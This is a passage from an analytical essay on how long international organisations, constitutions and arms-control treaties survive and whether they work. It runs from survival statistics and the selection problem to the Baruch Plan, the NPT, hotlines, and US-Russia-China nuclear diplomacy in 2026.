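Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ended. The study counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It therefore leaves out two-country arrangements such as New START and the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which are among the most important for reducing the risk of nuclear war.

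The 218 organisations ended in different ways. Governments dissolved 58 outright, including the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted another 48 as having faded away because they had shown no activity for more than ten years. In 61 cases a successor with a different membership or mandate took over, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and 40 organisations merged with or joined another. Only four reached an expiry date in their founding treaty. Successions and mergers are much less worrying than the other endings, because another organisation usually carries on at least part of the work. Excluding them, about 110 organisations ended, or a fifth of all those studied.

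The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half lasted less than two decades. But a new organisation's expected lifespan is much longer than 23 years, because that average leaves out the 343 organisations still running in 2015, including 11 of the 24 founded before 1900.

The 39% combines organisations that had existed for more than a century with others that had existed for ten years, so it is not a yearly risk either. Founding many new organisations would lower it even if none had become safer. A hazard rate is the number of endings divided by the total number of years that all the organisations existed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, calculated this for 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014. They counted successions and mergers as survival and found 136 endings,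 or 0.7% a year. Their data cover roughly 18,000 years of organisational life. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 endings took place over a similar total, the rate for endings of every kind would be about 1.2% a year, though this is a rough figure because the two datasets do not match exactly.

If an organisation had a constant 1.2% chance of ending each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 50 years and a 30% chance of lasting a century. At 0.7%, the chances would be about 70% and 50%. The lapsing institution in the earlier example had an average life of 50 years, which corresponds to 2% a year, so international organisations have done somewhat better on average.

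### Why so many end at the same time

The average covers periods that differ widely. A follow-up study, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), compared periods of upheaval with calmer ones. The last column of the table converts the ten-year shares into yearly rates.

| Period | Major upheaval | Share of organisations ending per decade | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
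| 1900–1913 | None identified | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1914–1923 | First World War and its aftermath | 35% | 4.2% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1939–1949 | Second World War and its aftermath | 27% | 3.1% |
| 1968–1978 | None identified | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1979–1988 | None identified | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1999–2016 | None identified | 6% | 0.6% |

The early rows are based on small numbers (16 organisations ended between 1914 and 1923), but the yearly rate around the First World War was about seven times the rate since 1999. This weakens the case for relying on institutions to prevent a great-power war, because they are most likely to collapse when relations between the great powers are at their worst. The clustering also suggests that backup institutions would often fail together.

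Some kinds of organisation are much more likely to end than others. To compare them, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox model, a statistical method that looks at the organisations still in existence at each age and estimates how much a given feature multiplies the risk of ending. An organisation still running at the end of the study counts as having lasted at least that long, which avoids the problem with the 23-year average. Security organisations had more than twice the risk of technical and scientific ones, and nearly four times the risk if successions and mergers count as survival. The gap widens because governments often replace a technical body when they close it, but tend not to replace a security organisation. When the First World War began, there were only two security organisations, both of which ended, and 19 technical ones, of which 17 survived.

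Several of those survivors still operate, including the International Telecommunication Union (founded in 1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874). Their longevity is weak evidence of how an arms inspectorate would fare, because a country that abandons shared postal rules mostly harms itself, while one that secretly builds extra missiles may gain an advantage.

Organisations with more members also lasted longer, with each additional member associated with about a 3% lower risk of ending. The causation may partly run the other way, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured membership at the end of each organisation's life. European organisations had about seven times the risk of global ones, which is unsurprising given that the world wars began in Europe.

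Rivalry between members can end even an organisation with unusual powers. The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the river open to shipping, collected tolls, issued binding regulations and borrowed money on private markets. Its independent income helped it survive near-bankruptcy during the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 and the 1930s slump in trade. But Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared the commission dissolved in 1940. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, which controlled most of the votes, rejected Western proposals to restore free navigation under a revised commission. The similar commission for the Rhine still operates, largely because the Western allies controlled that river after 1945.

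### Staff and withdrawals

Governments can choose an organisation's design, unlike the geopolitical climate. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested which design choices go with survival in a sample of 150 organisations. The estimated median lifespan was about 65 years, counting replacement and absorption as endings. The number of staff mattered most. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a tenth to a quarter of smaller organisations' risk of dying, depending on the model. Organisations with stronger powers, such as the authority to settle disputes, were less likely to be replaced, though these powers did not clearly protect them from ending altogether.

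A large staff could help an organisation survive. Officials can broker compromises between members, find new tasks when the old ones disappear, and look for other donors when a government stops paying. But governments also give more staff to organisations they already value, so some of these organisations would have lasted anyway. The data could also exaggerate the risk of having a small staff. Exact staff numbers were missing mostly for organisations that had failed, and when Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a sizeable secretariat in the literature, they recorded the organisation as small.

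Treaty clauses meant to help organisations adapt, such as those allowing amendment or withdrawal, made no clear difference. Majority voting seemed to help, but only after a risky first decade.

Debre and Dijkstra also found no clear effect from outside pressures, such as armed conflict between members or falling national incomes, and they argue that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's emphasis on outside shocks applies mainly to small organisations. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because all but one of Debre and Dijkstra's main models begin in 1945 and so omit most of the effects of the world wars. Only four large organisations in their sample died, and three of those deaths followed German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. A big secretariat probably protects an organisation from budget cuts and disagreements, but there is much less reason to think it would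 help the organisation survive a complete breakdown between great powers.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, report a similar gap in a larger dataset. They call an organisation major if it has at least 50 staff, strong legal powers, or at least half the world's states as members. By their first count, 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. Among the 49 organisations with at least 300 staff, only one had died. These figures exaggerate the protection that size gives, because an organisation needs time to recruit half the world's states. One that collapses after five years will usually be counted as minor, even if its founders meant it to be major.

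Losing a member is a more common threat to an organisation than a world war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined whether an organisation was more likely to end in the year after a member announced that it would leave. On average they found no significant link, which they consider somewhat reassuring. However, their estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring, since it is compatible with anything from a 60% fall in the risk to a sixfold rise.

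An organisation's survival seems to depend partly on which members leave. When a founding member announced its exit, the risk of the organisation ending was about five times as high. Sometimes the exit was probably a symptom of existing problems. The United States and Brazil, both founding members of the International Tin Council, left when demand for tin was falling. When an economically powerful member left, the estimated risk fell almost to zero, probably only because none of those organisations ended within a year. Five of the 51 that lost a powerful member ended later. Neither result remained significant when von Borzyskowski and Vabulas measured from the date an exit took effect rather than from its announcement.

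The individual cases are more informative. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, but it cut staff and reorganised, and other members gave more money. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore, ended a few years after Australia announced it was leaving. Australia produced 30% of the world's bauxite, so the group had little influence over the market without it. Arms control is closer to the bauxite case. A nuclear treaty might formally remain in force without one of the main nuclear powers, but it would no longer restrain the country that had left.

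### Organisations that exist but do not function

Survival statistics also count organisations that have stopped doing anything useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 organisations set up to promote trade between their members. About 52% were functioning, 10% were effectively dead, and 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held meetings but made little progress towards their goals.

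Gray separated functioning organisations from zombies using a gravity model, which uses the size of two countries' economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language or border to predict how much they will trade. An organisation counted as functioning if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. It counted as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted.

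Trade is a crude test because it depends on many things that an organisation cannot control, and some organisations have found other work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeping body. Still, the 38% is large enough to change how the survival figures look. If safety institutions resembled Gray's trade organisations, only about 58% of those that still exist would be functioning. An organisation with a 55% chance of lasting 50 years would then have roughly a 32% chance of still functioning by then.

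Gray found that organisations were more likely to function if their officials had real authority and worked in a city where people wanted to live. Gray estimated staff quality from the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for working in difficult cities. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when the organisation was founded but later became poor and violent. A report that CARICOM commissioned found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. The measure is indirect, and a dangerous capital may also be a sign of wider problems in a region, but the link held when Gray controlled for regional differences and members' wealth. If the finding carries over to safety institutions, inspectors' pay and working conditions may deserve as much attention as the treaty's wording.

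Experts can disagree about whether an organisation is alive. Gray counts the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, as a zombie from 1994 and as functioning again by 2013, after its members met following the Arab Spring. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead, on the grounds that it has not met since 2007. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, and sorting organisations into life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Regular checks like these could give governments time to repair a safety institution before it stopped working.

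### Constitutions and premodern states

A safeguard against existential risk may have to last for centuries, and few international organisations are old enough to show whether that is realistic. National constitutions and states have longer records. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that half of the constitutions written since 1789 lasted no more than about 19 years. Roughly a fifth last 50 years. These figures imply a hazard rate of 3% to 4% a year, close to the rate for international organisations during the world wars.

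Constitutions lasted longer when many groups helped write them, when they were detailed, and when they were fairly easy to amend. The last finding seems to contradict Debre and Dijkstra, who found no benefit from flexibility clauses. One possible explanation is that such clauses are harder to use in treaties. A legislature can often amend a constitution without everyone's agreement, but a change to a treaty commonly needs the consent of each country it would bind.

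The short life of constitutions is also less alarming than it looks, because a country that replaces its constitution usually keeps its courts, police and tax system. There may be no such institutions to rely on when a treaty lapses.

States can last much longer. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states, many of which lasted for centuries. The risk that a state would end rose steeply during roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enriched a few people at everyone else's expense.

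International organisations show the opposite pattern. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that their risk of ending is highest in the first three decades, then declines and levels off at around age 50. This pattern can appear even if no organisation becomes safer as it ages. Suppose that half of all new organisations have a constant 4% risk of ending each year, and the other half have a constant 0.5% risk. The average risk at the start is 2.25%. After 50 years, most of the high-risk organisations have ended, so the average risk among the survivors is about 1%.

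This sorting makes the result for premodern states more surprising. If fragile states disappeared first, the average risk of collapse should have fallen with age, but it rose. States may really have weakened as they aged. Gaps in the historical record may also have made young states look safer than they were, because a state that collapsed after ten years is less likely to have left any trace. If the ageing was real, a safety institution that had worked for a century could still be growing weaker, and its past success would not be a reason to stop checking it.

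### Whether treaties achieve their aims

An institution can last for decades without changing what governments do. The largest review of whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

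Hoffman and colleagues also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that seemed able to improve results outside trade and finance. This fits the laboratory results on binding votes, but it is weaker evidence because nobody assigned enforcement to treaties at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, in which case they would have cooperated without the penalties.

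An average across many treaties is also a poor guide to any one of them. Some of the most important treaties may have effects that this research tends to miss, because many studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out. If the treaty also changes how outsiders behave, for instance by making a weapon disreputable everywhere, both groups improve and the comparison shows little or no effect. So the review is a good reason to doubt that signing a treaty is enough, but it does not show that treaties on catastrophic risks are useless.

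### The selection problem

Comparing members with non-members can also make a useless treaty look very effective. Suppose 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 do. All 80 uninterested countries join a treaty banning them, along with four of the interested ones. The treaty has no effect, so half of the interested countries start a weapons programme whether or not they joined. Two of the 84 members start a programme, or about 2%, compared with eight of the 16 non-members, or 50%. The treaty therefore appears to have prevented nearly all proliferation among its members.

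This is the selection problem, which arises because states tend to join treaties that they already mean to keep. Political scientists have long known about it, and Gray mentions it as one reason for scepticism about international organisations in general. A review such as Hoffman's can only reduce the problem by giving more weight to studies that handle it well. But this bias usually makes treaties look better than they are, so it cannot easily explain why so many appeared to fail. It could explain that only if countries with worsening records were especially keen to join, as a government might sign a human rights treaty to deflect criticism.

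Findings about whether treaties work can depend heavily on the statistical method, as a dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the promise mostly identified governments that would have avoided restrictions anyway. Von Stein used a model that tries to account for both recorded and hidden reasons for making the promise, and found that the promise itself had little effect.

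Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both attract willing governments and then hold them to their word. They objected that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about the hidden factors. They instead used matching, which pairs each member with a non-member that looked similar before the member joined, and still found an effect. Neither method is completely convincing, because matching fails if nobody recorded the important difference between two governments, and a model of hidden motives is unreliable if its assumptions about them are wrong.

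The same difficulty affects the best-known statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for what countries wanted before they joined. They estimated each country's general willingness to join treaties from its record with other agreements, and used this to compare members and non-members more fairly. They concluded that, after allowing for selection, joining the treaty makes a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

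This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a country's enthusiasm for treaties may be a poor guide to its private plans for the bomb. A government could be keen on environmental and trade agreements and still want nuclear weapons, or could avoid treaties on principle and have no interest in the bomb. Few countries have ever tried to build one, so a handful of cases can have a large influence on the estimate. American security guarantees, threats of sanctions and controls on nuclear exports also discouraged proliferation during the same decades. Their effects are hard to separate from the treaty's, especially since the treaty may have made some of them easier to organise.

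The treaty probably reduced proliferation, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much. Fewer nuclear-armed states should mean fewer leaders who could start a nuclear war, but Fuhrmann and Lupu measured weapons programmes, not the chance of war. Estimating the treaty's effect on that chance requires the same kind of guesswork about escalation as the estimates based on near misses.

### Why arms control is rare

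Selection also happens before there is any treaty to study, because these datasets include only the treaties governments managed to agree on. For weapons, that is a small and unusual group. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) start from the puzzle of why rivals have very rarely agreed to limit their weapons. When two rivals both build more, they often end up with about the same balance of power as before, at great expense. Both would be better off agreeing to keep that balance and saving the money.

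Their explanation is that each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be confident that the other is not cheating, but the more an inspector sees, the more an enemy learns about where the weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to provide that confidence and low enough to be safe.

Suppose a country would trust its rival only if inspectors could visit at least 60% of the rival's missile sites. The rival believes that revealing more than 40% of the sites would leave it open to a surprise attack. No level of inspection satisfies both, so there is no deal, even if both governments want one and neither plans to cheat. Now suppose that engineers develop a way to count missiles reliably from visits to only 30% of the sites. Any level between 30% and 40% would then work. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement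 possible by revealing less, as long as it still gives the inspecting country the information it needs.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's government had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help the United States choose targets.

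Three cases are too few to show that this is the main obstacle everywhere. Governments may have other reasons to refuse inspections, such as domestic politics or a plan to cheat, and they can claim to fear spying to hide either one. The two superpowers also reached some agreements during the Cold War, partly because satellites let each side count the other's large missiles without sending inspectors. That is consistent with the theory, since counting missile silos from space revealed little that the other side did not already know.

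If Coe and Vaynman are right, the record of existing arms treaties is too optimistic a guide to new ones, because governments have mostly signed agreements whose monitoring they could tolerate. The weapons they left out may be the hardest to check safely. Hoffman's finding about enforcement makes this more serious, since nobody can punish a violation they cannot detect. Rivals may be least willing to accept the provisions most likely to make a weapons treaty work.

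## Nuclear agreements since 1945

The first serious plan for controlling nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international authority take over the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The plan failed, and governments turned to narrower agreements. Some of these are still in force after more than half a century, but the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

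### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan back to scientists who worried about an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced a detailed proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

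The committee assumed that inspection alone would not work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations may also be able to make bomb material, so an inspector has to guess what its owners intend. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under licence.

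Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a modified version to a UN commission in June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), explains that ownership would make inspection easier because, if only the Authority may lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands is "an unambiguous danger signal", whatever its owners claim. The Authority would also have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that its staff could recognise secret bomb work.

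The Authority's designers planned for its possible collapse by spreading its plants across many countries, so that no government would be left with all of them. But a government could have seized the plants on its own territory. Baruch estimated that this might give it a bomb within 12 months, compared with several years for a country starting from nothing. The Authority would have made a nuclear arms race less likely while it lasted, but its collapse could have started a faster one.

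The original report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on transparency and cooperation between the two powers. Baruch's main additions were swift and certain penalties for violations and a rule that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect violators. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban nuclear weapons first and destroy them within three months, that each government punish violations under its own laws, and that the veto stay.

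The two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs until the whole system was working. The United States could have learned what it wanted and then pulled out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan put the first risk on the Americans, who would have disarmed before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

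The veto mattered much less than the amount of argument about it suggests. As Wallace pointed out at the time, if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have gone to war with it without asking the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected the United States to keep its lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The problem that Coe and Vaynman describe was also severe, because any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for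 propaganda. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have changed this, although they caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their conclusion seems right for 1946, when one side had the bomb and the other was hurrying to build one. The case is weaker evidence about technologies that no rival has yet mastered, or that several have mastered equally.

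### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed. It mostly checks what governments do with their power stations and bomb-material plants, and owns none itself. Its main job comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members.

The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology. The obligations are uneven because the disarmament promise has no deadline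 and no inspectors.

The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and reports every movement. Inspectors check the records against what they find by weighing and sampling, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about one bomb's worth of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, within roughly the time it would take to make a weapon from it, which is about a month for separated plutonium.

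Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a small laboratory and hard at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Someone could therefore take enough for a bomb without inspectors detecting the loss from the records. Cameras and seals reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee had good reason to want such plants under international ownership.

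An IAEA audit also covers only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Most countries have accepted it, but a government planning to cheat has a reason to refuse.

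If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, where any of the five original nuclear powers can veto a penalty. The veto matters more in these cases than it did in 1946, when no vote would have restrained the United States or the Soviet Union. Sanctions can hurt a smaller country unless a great power protects it.

Inspections worked in North Korea, but the response did not stop the country from building a bomb. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years. After the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left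 the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in more than 8,000 country-years of membership. This record makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because most members never wanted the bomb. The countries that most wanted it often stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

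The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have lapsed in 1995, when its initial term of 25 years ended and members had to decide how long to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In return, governments without nuclear weapons received several promises, including a treaty banning nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and the Middle East has no such zone. The extension removed the danger of expiry, but it also deprived governments without nuclear weapons of their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

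### Hotlines and advance notice

Some agreements deal with the moments when luck mattered most. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took about half a day to arrive. In 1963 their governments set up the hotline, a pair of teleprinter links. Written messages left less room for mistranslation than telephone calls would have, and gave leaders time to think. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for an attack on Egypt or Syria.

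Later agreements added specific duties:

- Since 1971 each side has had to tell the other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create a risk of war.
- Since 1972 the two navies have had rules for avoiding dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks on each other's ships.
- In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange standard messages.
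- Since 1988 each side has had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a test launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres are meant to ensure that advance notice reaches the people who need it, which did not happen with the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962 or the Norwegian rocket in 1995. A staffed office that handles such messages every week is less likely to lose one than a foreign ministry that receives one a year. But the 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet missiles, so it did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre where their officers would compare data on launches from anywhere in the world, but it never opened.

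A hotline is less useful once an alarm has started. Soviet leaders would have had only a few minutes to act on the false warning of 1983, and an American denial might not have reassured them, since a real attacker would also deny it. Advance notice of a missile launch is more persuasive because it comes before anyone is frightened, and the other side can check it against what its radars later show.

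Some of the most dangerous nuclear relationships have less of this protection. In 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not warn its government. The missile killed no one, and Pakistan did not retaliate. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and China still have no agreement to notify each other of missile tests, although each has one with Russia. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), an analysis by the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended that they negotiate one.

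These modest agreements have lasted longer than the treaties that limit weapons. The hotline is 63 years old and the 1988 launch agreement is 38. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that they have lasted because the notifications reveal little that would help an enemy plan an attack. They also cost almost nothing and leave each side's forces unchanged. Nobody can count the wars they have prevented, but they address a clearly documented cause of near misses.

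### Limits on American and Russian weapons

Treaties that limit weapons impose much heavier obligations on their members. Four of the five below covered mainly the United States and the Soviet Union or its successors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles because each side feared that an enemy with good defences might strike first. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I and New START limited long-range nuclear forces. Open Skies allowed its more than 30 members to make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory.

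| Treaty | Entry into force | End | Years in force | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | October 1972 | June 2002 | 30 | United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| INF | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31 | United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied |
| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15 | Expired |
| Open Skies | January 2002 | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 | 19 with the United States, 20 with Russia | Withdrawals after disputes over compliance; other members remain |
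| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 | Expired |

The five treaties lasted 22 years on average, counting Open Skies as ending when the United States left. That is close to the 23-year average for international organisations that ended, but the causes differ. Only four of the 218 organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study reached a fixed expiry date, compared with two of these five treaties. None of the five ended because of a war between its members. A treaty between two powers can end whenever one of them decides it would be better off without it, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Its relations with Russia were fairly good at the time, but it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

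Expiry dates create gaps in treaty coverage. After START I expired, 14 months passed before New START took effect, and by early December 2026 the gap after New START had lasted ten months. One of the two treaties was therefore in force for 30 of the 32 years after December 1994, or 94% of the time. Inspections ran for only about 24 of those years, or 75%. They stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

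The number of warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. This fall of more than 80% would reduce the harm from an all-out war, but it does less to reduce the chance of one. New START still allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, which is enough to destroy the other's major cities.

The INF Treaty probably reduced reliance on luck more than one would expect from the number of missiles destroyed. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, a small part of their arsenals, but these included American Pershing II missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for a long-range missile from the United States. Removing the Pershing IIs gave Soviet officers more time to recognise a false alarm, something the Chatham House report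 recommends.

### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. President Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two governments worked out a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The editorial, from an American group that campaigns for such treaties, blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate another. Russia shares the responsibility because it suspended its participation in 2023. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new agreement to include China, which had long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts.

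Diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks in New York in April and May 2026 reviewing how the Non-Proliferation Treaty was working, but failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the chief obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

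The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over a Russian-occupied nuclear power station in Ukraine. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the latest failure "disastrous". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused each deadlock, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

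"Disastrous" may be too strong, because only four of the eleven conferences since 1975 have produced an agreed final document, and the treaty's obligations remain in force without one. But three conferences in a row had never failed before, and the dispute over Iran could do more lasting damage than the lack of a final document. Governments accept inspections partly because they expect to be safer as a result. If a country's enemies bomb the sites that inspectors visit, other governments may conclude that declaring a site makes it a target.

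Disputes over testing grew as well. American officials accuse China of setting off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020. An explosion that small, about 1/1,500 as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, is hard to identify from a distance. At a UN side event in October, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that nobody can verify compliance with the test ban treaty's complete prohibition. American and Chinese officials have discussed the accusation quietly, and CNN reported that they had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites. Chinese officials denied proposing any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The five original nuclear powers also met in October, in a series of talks that began in 2010, but none of them has described the results.

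On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for the first summit of their three countries. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons and no timetable for talks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026), but the leaders announced no steps for managing nuclear risks.

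In Shenzhen, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate, which suggests an opening. But the sides still seem far apart. Trump told Fox News that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, more than half of the American stockpile of about 3,700, in exchange for China stopping its own build-up.

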